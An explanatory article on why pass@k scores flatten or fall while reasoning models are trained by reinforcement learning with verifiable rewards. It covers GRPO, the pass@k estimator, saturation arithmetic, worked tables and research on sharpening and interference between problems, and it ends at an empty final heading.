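# Why pass@k flattens early when reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning, and what it leaves unseen

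## What does a pass@k training curve show?

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers sampled from a language model is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. It applies to problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a single numerical result or programming tasks with unit tests. Researchers use it to follow a model through reinforcement learning, the training stage behind today's reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. They save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals, compute pass@k for each, and plot the scores against the number of training steps. The curve often rises briefly, then flattens or falls while the model is still changing.

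### How the training works

The reinforcement learning discussed here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) compares it with the two other common ways of training a model further after it has learned from a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model example answers to imitate, and classic preference tuning scores the model's answers with a second model trained on people's preferences. The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open language models. The models' developers used roughly 30,000 mathematics and instruction-following prompts and gave a reward of 10 for each answer the program found correct and 0 otherwise. Later work mostly uses 1 and 0.

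In each training step, the current model produces several complete answers, including the reasoning, to every problem in a batch. Each answer is called a rollout, and the rollouts for one problem form its rollout group, which often has 8 or 16 members. The training program marks each rollout right or wrong, usually by checking only the final answer. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the better rollouts more probable and the worse ones less probable, and the next batch starts from the adjusted model. The model learns only from its own answers, never from correct solutions supplied to it.

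"Better" needs a standard of comparison. The most widely used one comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced as a cheaper variant of an older algorithm, PPO. PPO trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect; GRPO drops that network and uses the average of the rollout group. If the rewards in a group are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

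A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

and every token of that rollout gets the same number. A positive advantage pushes the probability of those tokens up and a negative one pushes it down, with a limit on how far a single update can go. Suppose two rollouts out of eight are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. With only one correct rollout the figures are +2.65 and −0.38: a rare success gets a harder push.

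Now suppose all eight are correct. Every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero when all eight are wrong. (In both cases the standard deviation is zero too, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator.) The algorithm learns nothing from these uniform groups, however much computing went into producing them. All-correct groups become more common as a model improves. In an experiment in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), another 443 training prompts had reached the all-correct state by step 80.

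### From a success rate to pass@k

Behind each problem stands a success rate, p: the probability that a single rollout from the current model is marked correct. Pass@1 is the average of p over the test. For larger k, the chance that k independent rollouts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass@k is the average of this quantity over the problems. A problem with p = 1/8 contributes 0.125 to pass@1 and 0.656 to pass@8.

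Pass@k on a whole test is calculated for each problem and then averaged, so it can't be worked out from the test's pass@1. Suppose a model takes two tests of two problems each. On the first, it has p = 0.5 on both problems. On the second, it always solves one problem and never solves the other. Pass@1 is 0.5 on both tests, but pass@8 is 0.996 on the first and 0.5 on the second. Two models with equal pass@1 can therefore have very different pass@k. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) also uses two-problem datasets to show that the success rate alone determines the curve for a single problem, while a benchmark reports an average of such curves.

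The true p is never known. An evaluator draws n rollouts for a problem, counts c correct ones, and has to estimate pass@k from those two numbers. The obvious shortcut is to put c/n in place of p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that the shortcut comes out too low on average, and gave the estimator that has since become standard:

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

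C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n, so the fraction is the probability that k rollouts drawn from the n without replacement are all wrong. With n = 16, c = 2 and k = 8, there are 12,870 ways to choose eight rollouts, and 3,003 of them use only the fourteen wrong ones. The fraction is therefore 0.233, and the estimate is 0.767. The shortcut gives 0.656 from the same rollouts.

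The figure of 0.767 is a noisy estimate for this one problem, whose real success rate could easily be 0.05 or 0.25. The standard estimator's advantage is that it is correct on average over repeated evaluations. Suppose the real p is exactly 1/8, so that the real pass@8 is 0.656, and the evaluator repeatedly draws sixteen rollouts. Sometimes c will be 0 and sometimes 4. The standard estimator averages exactly 0.656. The shortcut averages 0.574, because 1 − (1 − p)^k rises steeply at small p and then levels off, so an unlucky count lowers the result by more than an equally lucky one raises it. Chen and colleagues found that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k. An evaluator who used the shortcut and switched to more rollouts halfway through a run would see pass@k go up even if the model had not changed.

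At k = 1 the estimator is c/n, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out. At k = n it is 1 if any rollout was correct and 0 otherwise. A pass@256 computed from 256 rollouts is therefore a count of problems solved at least once, and one lucky rollout can add a problem to that count.

### Where the metric came from

Pass@k was first used in code generation, well before RLVR. Chen and colleagues adapted it from 2019 work on turning pseudocode into programs when they presented OpenAI's Codex model. The earlier version drew only k samples per task and recorded whether any passed, which made the score noisy. The Codex team instead drew 200 samples per task and applied the new estimator for k up to 100. On HumanEval, their set of 164 hand-written programming problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample and 70.2% with 100. The metric made practical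 sense for code generation because a programmer who has unit tests can run a hundred candidates and keep one that passes.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) took repeated sampling much further, to 10,000 samples per problem, and called the share of problems solved by any sample "coverage". On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, an open model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250. The paper also showed how much depends on having a way to check answers, which for pass@k on mathematics means already knowing the correct one. On a set of mathematics problems, a small Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. But when answers were chosen without a key, by majority vote (taking the most frequent final answer) or by a learned scoring model, the largest improvement over the same range was from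 40.50% to 41.41%.

The connection with reinforcement learning dates from the DeepSeekMath paper of February 2024. To find out why their training worked, Shao and colleagues compared the model before and after reinforcement learning on two mathematics tests. Training had raised majority-vote accuracy but not pass@k, so correct answers had become more common among the samples without the model solving more problems. They interpreted this as better selection among answers the model could already give. The evidence was narrow, since it covered one 7-billion-parameter model and the comparison was with an instruction-tuned version instead of the pretrained base model. The reward also came from a learned model instead of a rule, so this was not strictly RLVR. The pattern has nonetheless appeared many times since.

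### Two plots that look alike

People use "the pass@k curve" for two different graphs, which causes a good deal of confusion. A sampling curve plots pass@k against k for one checkpoint, while a training curve plots pass@k at a fixed k against training steps. The training curve for k = 8 plots the value at k = 8 from each checkpoint's sampling curve.

A sampling curve can never fall, since an extra rollout cannot undo a success. It flattens when the remaining unsolved problems have success rates too low for a few more samples to matter. A flat curve therefore means that extra samples add little over the range plotted, and a longer range may show further gains. The Llama model just mentioned gained another fifteen points after its hundredth sample.

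A level training curve shows only that the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the test has not changed between checkpoints. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) published both level and falling curves from a GRPO run in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH, with groups of eight rollouts, and tested it on held-out problems from the same collection and on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems. All scores are percentages.

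| Training step | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 34.5 | 96.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 74.4 | 97.2 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 75.4 | 96.0 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 76.3 | 95.4 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

In the first 150 steps, pass@1 on MATH500 more than doubled, while pass@256 changed by one point, or five of the 500 problems. A plot of pass@256 alone would be almost level through the most productive part of the run. On Omni-MATH, pass@256 falls across the same checkpoints, so the curve's shape depends on the test as well as the model.

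The sampling curve can flatten while the training curve rises steeply. Before training, the sampling curve on MATH500 climbs 62 points between k = 1 and k = 256. At step 450 it climbs only 19, because the model now gets most of these problems right at the first attempt. The same improvement produces the steep early rise in the pass@1 training curve.

The curve also depends on the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning starts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) tracks pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32. When reinforcement learning started directly from the pretraining checkpoint, both rose, which shows that a level or falling pass@k curve, though common, is not inevitable under RLVR.

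Because results at small and large k can diverge in this way, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting pass@k at k = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. Comparing checkpoints also requires constant sampling settings, because a change in temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, can by itself alter the curve's shape. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one Codex model was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

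### Has learning stopped, or only the metric?

A flat stretch in the curve has several possible causes, which call for different responses. The model may have stopped improving on this kind of problem. Pass@k may have little room left to rise because the model's success rate on most problems already makes at least one correct answer in k attempts nearly certain. Or the model may be improving on some problems while getting worse on others, so the average barely changes.

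There is evidence for more than one of these. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the success rate on the training problems kept rising after the fifth pass through the data, from 68.7% to 77.1%, while pass@1 on a held-out test stayed at around 72%. Pass@1 is a plain average and had plenty of room to rise, so it seems that learning continued in this run but stopped carrying over to new problems. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports a different mechanism behind a similar curve. The model kept solving problems it had not solved before, but pass@1 levelled off early because the model stopped solving others.

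The curve alone cannot separate these cases, because it shows one average per checkpoint and omits the success rates used to calculate it. Even those rates would not show how training has rearranged the model's outputs. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) observes that pass@k depends only on the total probability of correct answers, not on how the outputs produce that total. A plateau also does not set a limit on later training. Pass@k describes repeated sampling from the current model, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* states that it neither predicts nor bounds what further training can achieve. There is a separate, heated dispute over whether a flat or falling curve at large k means that RLVR adds no ability the base model lacked.

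## Why does pass@k flatten while the success rate is still rising?

The formula for pass@k is enough to flatten the curve. A problem gets full credit if at least one of k rollouts is correct, and a model is almost certain to reach that threshold long before it solves the problem reliably. Further improvement raises the success rate p but barely changes pass@k.

### How quickly one problem saturates

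Take a single problem, for which pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and suppose training raises p slightly. Differentiating gives the change in pass@k per unit of change in p:

slope = k(1 − p)^(k−1)

The factor k appears because each of the k rollouts has become slightly more likely to be correct. The factor (1 − p)^(k−1) is the probability that the other k − 1 rollouts all fail, which is the only case where an extra correct rollout matters. Near p = 0 the others almost always fail, so the slope is close to k, and raising p by 0.001 adds about 0.016 to pass@16. At p = 0.30 the slope for k = 16 is 0.076, and the same increase adds less than 0.0001. For k = 1 the slope is 1 at every p, so pass@1 never saturates in this way. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, give the example of p = 0.5 and k = 10, where the probability that all ten rollouts fail is already below 0.001, so a higher success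 rate adds almost nothing to pass@10.

Pass@k flattens at a success rate p of roughly 3/k, if we take 0.95 as the threshold. It reaches 0.95 when (1 − p)^k = 0.05. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so kp is about 3. Statisticians call the same approximation the rule of three and use it in reverse, to put a 95% upper limit of 3/k on p after k attempts with no success. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* applies it to problems with no success in 128 rollouts and gets an upper limit of 3/128, or 0.023.

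| k | p at which pass@k reaches 0.95 | 3/k | Pass@k at p = 0.01 | Gain in pass@k when p rises from 0.30 to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | – | 0.010 | 0.300 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.077 | 0.057 |
| 16 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.149 | 0.003 |
| 64 | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.474 | below 0.001 |
| 256 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.924 | below 0.001 |

The rule somewhat overestimates the threshold for small k and is nearly exact from k = 64 upwards. At k = 256 the threshold is very low. A model that fails 98 attempts out of 100 has p = 0.02 and already reaches a pass@256 of 0.994. Improving from there to solving the problem every time would add only 0.006 to pass@256.

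This is also why pass@k flattens early. Suppose training raises p on one problem at a steady rate, from 0.05 to 0.85 over 800 steps. Pass@256 is flat from the first step. Pass@16 reaches 0.95 after about 120 steps and pass@8 after about 260, while pass@1 rises for all 800.

In their 2026 work on overtraining, Chen and colleagues relate the slope to the success counts recorded during training. With eight rollouts per problem, the lowest nonzero success rate that training can record is 1/8, and at p = 1/8 pass@256 differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹⁵. Because a count of one in eight is only a rough guide to p, they average the slope over all the values of p that could have produced the count, treating every value as equally likely beforehand. For pass@256, the average slope is 8.73 after no successes in eight, 0.27 after one, and below 0.01 after two or more. They conclude that most updates in ordinary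 RLVR go to problems that can no longer raise pass@256.

The starting assumption is optimistic, though. Even for a problem with no successes in eight rollouts, it implies an expected pass@256 of about 0.97, which is implausibly high for a difficult competition problem. A problem with p = 0.002 has a pass@256 of only 0.40, yet about one in sixty of its rollout groups will contain a success. One success in eight therefore makes saturation at k = 256 likely but not certain.

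### A worked test of 100 problems

A test mixes problems with very different success rates, and the average can behave in ways that no single problem does. As a hypothetical example, a test has 100 problems, each worth one percentage point, and is used to score three checkpoints from one run. For each group of problems, the table gives the success rate and the contribution to the score at each checkpoint.

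| Group | p | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 40 problems | 0.30 → 0.60 → 0.90 | 12.0 → 24.0 → 36.0 | 39.9 → 40.0 → 40.0 | 40.0 → 40.0 → 40.0 |
| B, 30 problems | 0.05 → 0.25 → 0.50 | 1.5 → 7.5 → 15.0 | 16.8 → 29.7 → 30.0 | 30.0 → 30.0 → 30.0 |
| C, 10 problems | 0.01 → 0.002 → 0 | 0.10 → 0.02 → 0 | 1.5 → 0.3 → 0 | 9.2 → 4.0 → 0 |
| D, 5 problems | 0 → 0.03 → 0.05 | 0 → 0.15 → 0.25 | 0 → 1.9 → 2.8 | 0 → 5.0 → 5.0 |
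| The other 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole test | | 13.6 → 31.7 → 51.3 | 58.1 → 71.9 → 72.8 | 79.2 → 79.0 → 75.0 |

Pass@1 rises by 18.1 points in the first half of the run and 19.6 in the second, so learning has, if anything, sped up. Nearly all of the gain comes from groups A and B. Groups C and D have such low success rates that they hardly affect the average.

Pass@16 rises by 13.8 points in the first half of training and by 0.9 in the second. Most of the first gain comes from group B, where each problem's success rate rises from p = 0.05 to p = 0.25, which raises its pass@16 from 0.56 to 0.99. Group A's success rate doubles over the same period but adds only 0.13 points, because its problems were above the threshold of 0.17 from the start. By the second checkpoint group B is above the threshold too, so doubling its success rate in the second half adds only 0.3 points. Over that half, group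 D adds 0.9 points and group C subtracts 0.3.

Pass@16 levels off at 72 halfway through the run, while the success rate is still rising. Almost all of the remaining 28 points come from problems with success rates at or near zero. Groups A and B together account for only 0.3 of them, so further improvement on these 70 problems can raise pass@16 by at most 0.3 points. Someone looking only at pass@16 would conclude that the model had stopped improving halfway through, especially since a plateau at 72 doesn't look like a ceiling.

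At k = 256, groups A and B contribute a constant 70 points from the first checkpoint on, so any change in the curve comes from the fifteen problems in C and D. In the first half of training, C loses 5.2 points and D gains 5.0, so the total hardly changes. In the second half, C loses its last 4.0 points. D's success rate still rises from 0.03 to 0.05, but D already had its full 5 points, so it can't offset C's loss and the score falls to 75. The example assumes these changes in C and D and doesn't explain how training causes them.

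The numbers are invented, but the MATH500 scores that Yue and colleagues measured follow the same pattern. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* also checked the formula against real models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It estimated each problem's success rate p from 128 rollouts, calculated the pass@k curve those rates imply, and compared it with the measured curve. The mean squared error was below 10⁻⁴, which means a typical error of about one percentage point or less. Independent rollouts should produce such close agreement, so we learn little about reasoning from it, but it supports using per-problem success rates to explain the whole curve. The paper attributes falling scores at large k to a polarisation of those rates, with training pushing some towards one and others towards zero.

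### Pass@k as a weighted average

There is another way to see the saturation, which works for a whole test at once. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, define Cover@τ as the share of problems whose success rate is at least τ, and prove that

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ

The weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1) is the slope from before, with τ in place of p. It is also the density of the Beta(1, k) distribution, so the weights integrate to 1 and pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds.

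The proof takes a few lines. For a problem with success rate p, pass@k is zero at p = 0, so it equals the integral of its own slope from 0 to p:

1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫₀^p k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ

We can extend the integral to 1 without changing its value if we multiply the integrand by an indicator that is 1 when p ≥ τ and 0 otherwise, because the indicator removes everything above p. When we average both sides over the problems in the test, the left side becomes pass@k. On the right, the weight is the same for every problem, so we only need to average the indicator. Its average is the share of problems with p ≥ τ, which is Cover@τ.

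For k = 1, the weight is 1 at every threshold, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. An increase in the share of problems solved at least 80% of the time counts as much as an equal increase in the share solved at least 5% of the time. As k grows, the weight shifts towards thresholds near zero. The share of the weight below a threshold τ is 1 − (1 − τ)^k, which is also the pass@k formula, so 95% of the weight lies below roughly 3/k. For pass@256, half the weight lies below a threshold of 0.0027.

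In the 100-problem test, groups A and B improved between the second and third checkpoints only at thresholds from 0.25 to 0.90. That range carries 65% of the weight in pass@1, 1% in pass@16 and almost none in pass@256.

When k is very large, only thresholds close to zero count, and pass@k becomes the share of problems the model has any chance of solving. Dragoi and colleagues show that this share can mean little. They use a set of probability questions from the OMEGA benchmark whose test answers take only 30 different values. Given 8,192 samples per question, the untrained model solved every question at least once. A program that guessed uniformly among the 30 values would have a pass@256 of 99.98%.

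The same weights apply when comparing two checkpoints. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) uses them to show that two pass@k curves can cross no more often than the difference between the two distributions of success rates changes sign. In the example, the first checkpoint has more problems with success rates above each threshold up to 0.01 (80 against 75), and the last has more above each threshold from there to 0.90. The difference changes sign once, so the curves cross once. The last checkpoint is better for up to 78 samples, and the first is better from 79 on.

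### Choosing k

A smaller k delays saturation, but it also means that rare successes barely affect the score. On the same 100 problems, pass@4 rises from 36.4 to 60.1 and then to 69.0. It gains 8.9 points in the second half, where pass@16 gained less than one. When the five problems in group D first become solvable, pass@4 rises by only 0.6 points, while pass@256 rises by 5.0. When group C is lost completely, pass@4 falls by 0.4 points and pass@256 by 9.2.

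Some changes during training do show up mainly at large k. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a 1,000-step GRPO run in which the average reward showed no upward trend over the last 150 steps, while pass@64 on one category of questions rose from 0.78 to 0.81. This is possible because pass@64 rises steeply with p when p is near zero. Lifting six problems in a hundred from p = 0 to p = 0.01 adds nearly three points to pass@64 but only 0.06 points to pass@1. This run is weak evidence of such a change, because each batch held only two problems with eight rollouts each, and a reward that noisy could hide a modest rise. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that, up to step 160 of training a 7-billion-parameter model, pass@1 rose while pass@k at the largest k fell sharply. After that, both rose slowly.

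Researchers have chosen quite different values of k. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends 2 to 32, arguing that a larger k gives flawed reasoning more chances to hit the right answer and shrinks the differences between models. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) stops at k = 8 to save computation, and draws only eight rollouts per question. The stated aim is to measure how much a model's reasoning capability expands, but pass@8 is poorly suited to that because a problem whose success rate has risen from zero to p = 0.01 has a pass@8 of only 0.077.

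No range of k suits every test, because saturation depends on the success rates of the test's problems. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues on overtraining, the untrained model already scored 96.2% on MATH-500 at k = 256, which left little room for improvement. The same model scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, a much harder competition, and one of their training methods raised that to 63.3%. A gain of three problems out of thirty is weak evidence for the method, but it shows that the score could still rise. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* sorts problems by the base model's success rate, p, which helps in matching k to a test. Its "boundary" class contains problems with p below 0.10 and pass@256 above 0.4, which means p above about 0.002. Pass@64 and pass@256 respond to changes in p within this class, but very little to changes above it.

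Whether a model has improved also depends on the choice of k. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, which with right-or-wrong marking is pass@1, so a run can succeed at its objective while pass@256 stays flat. Zhang and colleagues changed the objective by multiplying each correct rollout's contribution to the update by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the model's success rate on the problem. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with k set to 1, 2, 4 or 8, and it tended to do best at the pass@k it was trained for. They argue that the field should agree on a k for measuring reasoning capacity before debating whether reinforcement learning improves it. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that optimising for a larger k can, under certain conditions, raise pass@k and lower pass@1 in a single update, because the weights favour problems the model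 rarely solves.

One way to avoid picking a single k is to divide each pass@k by k and add up the results for every k. The slopes of these terms with respect to p sum to 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p, which is also the slope of log p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a training method on this identity. On a logarithmic scale, raising p from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8. But the average of log p is awkward to report as a score, because a single problem with p = 0 makes it minus infinity. Its large-k terms also take many rollouts to estimate when p is small.

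Verma recommends reporting pass@1 for claims about reliability and pass@k for claims about coverage, and not switching between them without saying so to make a result look better. Plotting pass@k at several values of k requires no extra sampling, because the standard estimator can use the counts from 256 rollouts per problem to calculate it for every k up to 256.

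## What in the training process stops pass@k from rising, or makes it fall?

The formula explains why pass@k levels off while success rates rise, but pass@k can fall only if the model's success rate drops on some problems. In the run that Yue and colleagues followed, this happened even on the training problems. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on those 2,000 problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 66.3% to 64.3%, compared with 67.2% for the base model. Poor transfer to new problems can't be the whole explanation, because the model got worse at some of the problems it was still training on.

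Updates from a problem's own rollouts change its success rate, and so do the side effects of updates from other problems. Rarely solved problems produce few updates of their own, which leaves them exposed to these side effects.

### Problems with no correct rollout

As explained earlier, GRPO learns nothing from uniform groups. For a problem with success rate p and a group of G rollouts, the chance that every answer is wrong is (1 − p)^G, and the chance that every answer is right is p^G. With eight rollouts the figures are:

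| p | All eight wrong | Mixed | All eight right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 98.4% | 1.6% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 7.7% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 66.3% | 33.7% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 99.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.90 | 0% | 57.0% | 43.0% |
| 0.99 | 0% | 7.7% | 92.3% |

The problems in the top two rows are the ones that could still raise pass@256. Each gets 160 rollouts over 20 passes through the training data. If p stayed at 0.01 throughout, the chance that all 160 were wrong would be 20%, and at p = 0.002 it would be 73%. A model can therefore finish a long run without one useful update from a problem it had a fair chance of solving in 256 attempts.

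Zhou points out in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that a group whose rollouts are all wrong does not reward the wrong answers. The problem contributes nothing to that update. A group needs at least one correct rollout to help, and when each rollout has a 1% chance of being correct, only about 7.5% of groups have exactly one.

Larger groups are more likely to include these rare successes. With 32 rollouts, the share of all-wrong groups at p = 0.01 falls from 92% to 72%. When Yue and colleagues made this change, pass@k improved slightly at large k, though the base model still overtook the trained one. Shorter training may also have contributed to the improvement. They stopped after 220 steps because each step took more computation, and in their main run a model with less training had a higher pass@256.

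### Problems that the model already solves

All-correct groups are rare at the start of a run but can dominate it by the end. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on the roughly 7,500 competition mathematics problems in the MATH training set. Over the run, the share of training weight on problems with seven or eight correct rollouts out of eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. Under GRPO, a group with eight correct rollouts provides no learning signal, and one with seven mostly makes the single wrong answer less likely.

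In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can still learn from problems it nearly always solves. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, drew 128 rollouts for every MATH training problem, and kept the 2,147 problems with between one and seven wrong answers. For each problem, they took one wrong rollout, cut it off partway, and trained the model to continue from there. They chose the cut so that about half of the continuations would still reach the right answer. A problem that the model nearly always solved from the beginning thus became one with a success rate near 0.5, where almost every group of rollouts contains both right and wrong answers.

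The base model averaged 40.6% over five mathematics tests. Ordinary RLVR on the same 2,147 problems brought it to 40.7%, and RLVR on the full MATH training set to 40.9%. Training from the beginnings of wrong rollouts brought it to 44.5%, slightly more than the 44.0% from training on an equal number of new medium-difficulty problems. Where the rollouts were cut mattered little, since cutting every wrong rollout at half its length gave 44.3%.

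This score also stopped rising after 600 steps. Another 600 steps on the same beginnings did not improve it, but fresh wrong rollouts from the updated model raised it to 45.0%, a small further gain. Training also made the model better at recovering from a bad start but less able to benefit from a good one. Providing the first 30% of a correct solution raised the base model's success rate by 20.0 points and the trained model's by 12.1.

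Kim and colleagues used one small model and measured average accuracy, so their result doesn't establish whether pass@k at large k would also rise. It does show that the way problems are sampled during training can cause a plateau, even when neither the model nor the data has reached a limit.

### Why common solutions gain most

Once the uniform groups drop out, the updates come from problems the model solves some of the time. On these, training favours the correct solutions the model already produces often. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, one with probability 0.20 and the other 0.01. The common solution appears twenty times as often among the rollouts, so training reinforces it twenty times as often, and each update makes it more common still. Researchers call this concentration of probability "sharpening".

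The bias may be stronger than these frequencies imply. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) studied GRPO on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so a lucky guess cannot count as a success. They drew 32 proofs per theorem, ranked them by their probability under the original model, and checked whether training had made each correct proof more probable. Training usually raised the probability of correct proofs that were already probable, but almost never that of the rarest ones, even though these had appeared in the group and earned the full reward. Nothing in the GRPO objective favours probable proofs, so they suspect that the bias comes from the optimiser, which turns the objective into changes in the weights.

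The trained model beat the original at small k but fell behind it at large k. He et al. tried two remedies. One was to cut the reward for correct proofs by up to about a quarter, with the largest cut for the most probable proofs. The other was to take more gradient steps on each batch. GRPO limits how far a batch can move the probability of any one rollout, so once the probable proofs reach that limit, the extra steps mainly raise the probability of the rare ones. During one pass through 9,600 theorems, the original model solved 7,707, ordinary GRPO solved 7,860, and GRPO with both changes solved 8,065. The changes slightly lowered pass@1. The proofs were at most 512 tokens long, and He et al. caution that long chains of reasoning may behave differently.

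Sharpening on a problem does not by itself lower pass@k for that problem. If the probability of the first solution in the example rises from 0.20 to 0.50 and that of the second falls from 0.01 to zero, the model has lost a solution, but p has risen from 0.21 to 0.50. For pass@k to fall, sharpening on one problem has to lower p on others.

### How an update on one problem affects another

It can reach them because the model uses the same weights for every problem. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, write the effect of a small update on one rollout as

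change in log-probability of solution y′ to problem x′ ≈ η · K · A

Here η is the learning rate, A is the advantage of the rollout used in the update, and K is the dot product of the gradients for that rollout and for y′. If the gradients point in similar directions, K is positive, and reinforcing the rollout also makes y′ more probable. If they point in opposite directions, K is negative, and reinforcing the rollout makes y′ less probable. A correct solution to a rarely solved problem can therefore lose probability without ever appearing in a rollout group.

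Nguyen and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math and Llama models and about 40,000 mathematics problems. In the run they analyse most closely, pass@1 rose throughout, while pass@256, averaged over four tests, fell below the base model's after about 300 steps. To look for interference, they saved solutions that the base model had written and tracked the probability of the correct ones, which fell during training. Across pairs of checkpoints, larger drops in this probability went with larger falls in pass@128.

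This fits the account but does not prove it. A model that starts to phrase its solutions differently will also give its old solutions a lower probability, even if its success rate does not fall. We should also expect some link between the probability of correct solutions and pass@k, whatever caused the change.

Other experiments suggest that interference depends heavily on the training data. *ReSI-Math* (2026) trained a vision-language model on one problem at a time and found that returning to an earlier problem could suppress what the model had since learned from others. In the cross-domain study described earlier, by contrast, training on six subjects together worked about as well as training on each one separately. But in the same study, training only on the harder mathematics problems gave 73.1% accuracy on the HumanEval programming tasks, compared with 82.3% for the unfiltered set.

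Problems that the base model solves equally often can also have very different success rates after training. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) suggests a reason, drawing on Liu's analysis of solution strategies that many problems share. If training favours one strategy, success rates rise together on the problems it solves and can fall on those that need a different one. Liu derives conditions under which a gain in pass@1 forces a loss on some problems.

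### A model of how rare solutions disappear

Zhou's two-mode model combines the missing signal and the side effects. For a given problem, it divides everything the language model might write into a correct mode with probability w and an incorrect mode with probability 1 − w, so w is the success rate. If training could average over all possible rollouts, it would always raise w by multiplying the odds of the correct mode. A factor of ten, for example, would take w from 0.01 to 0.09. Real training samples only eight rollouts at a time. While a rare correct mode goes unsampled, updates on other problems keep changing the weights, and the mode may become too improbable to find before training has reinforced it.

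The model simplifies the outcome to a threshold. Above it, training commits to the correct mode and w becomes 1. Below it, training commits to the incorrect mode and w becomes 0. The resulting change in pass@k is

+(1 − w)^k above the threshold, and −[1 − (1 − w)^k] below it.

If one problem starts at w = 0.30 and another at w = 0.01, on either side of the threshold, training moves the first to 1 and the second to 0. At k = 1, the first gains 0.70 and the second loses 0.01, so pass@1 rises. At k = 256, the first gains almost nothing and the second loses 0.92, so pass@256 falls. This is the polarisation of success rates that *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* inferred from the shape of the curves. However, the threshold is an assumption that Zhou does not derive from GRPO, and real training rarely drives a success rate all the way to 0 or 1.

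If the model is right, the losses should fall mainly on problems that the base model solves rarely but not never. Zhou tested this on 3,000 problems, using the "boundary" class described earlier (p below 0.10 but pass@256 above 0.4). Ordinary GRPO lost an average of 654 boundary problems that the base model had solved. For training problems that the base model failed in all eight rollouts, Zhou then replaced the GRPO update with a penalty for moving away from the base model's outputs. The losses fell to 91. Stopping GRPO at step 300 instead of step 1,000 also reduced the damage, without lowering pass@1.

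These measurements deserve less weight than the reasoning behind the model. Zhou's first GRPO run has the same four scores that Yue and colleagues published for their checkpoint at step 150 (25.1 and 68.3 on Omni-MATH, 74.4 and 97.2 on MATH500). Zhou describes a separate run of 1,000 steps, and two separate runs are unlikely to match to the decimal on all four scores.

### When more training does harm

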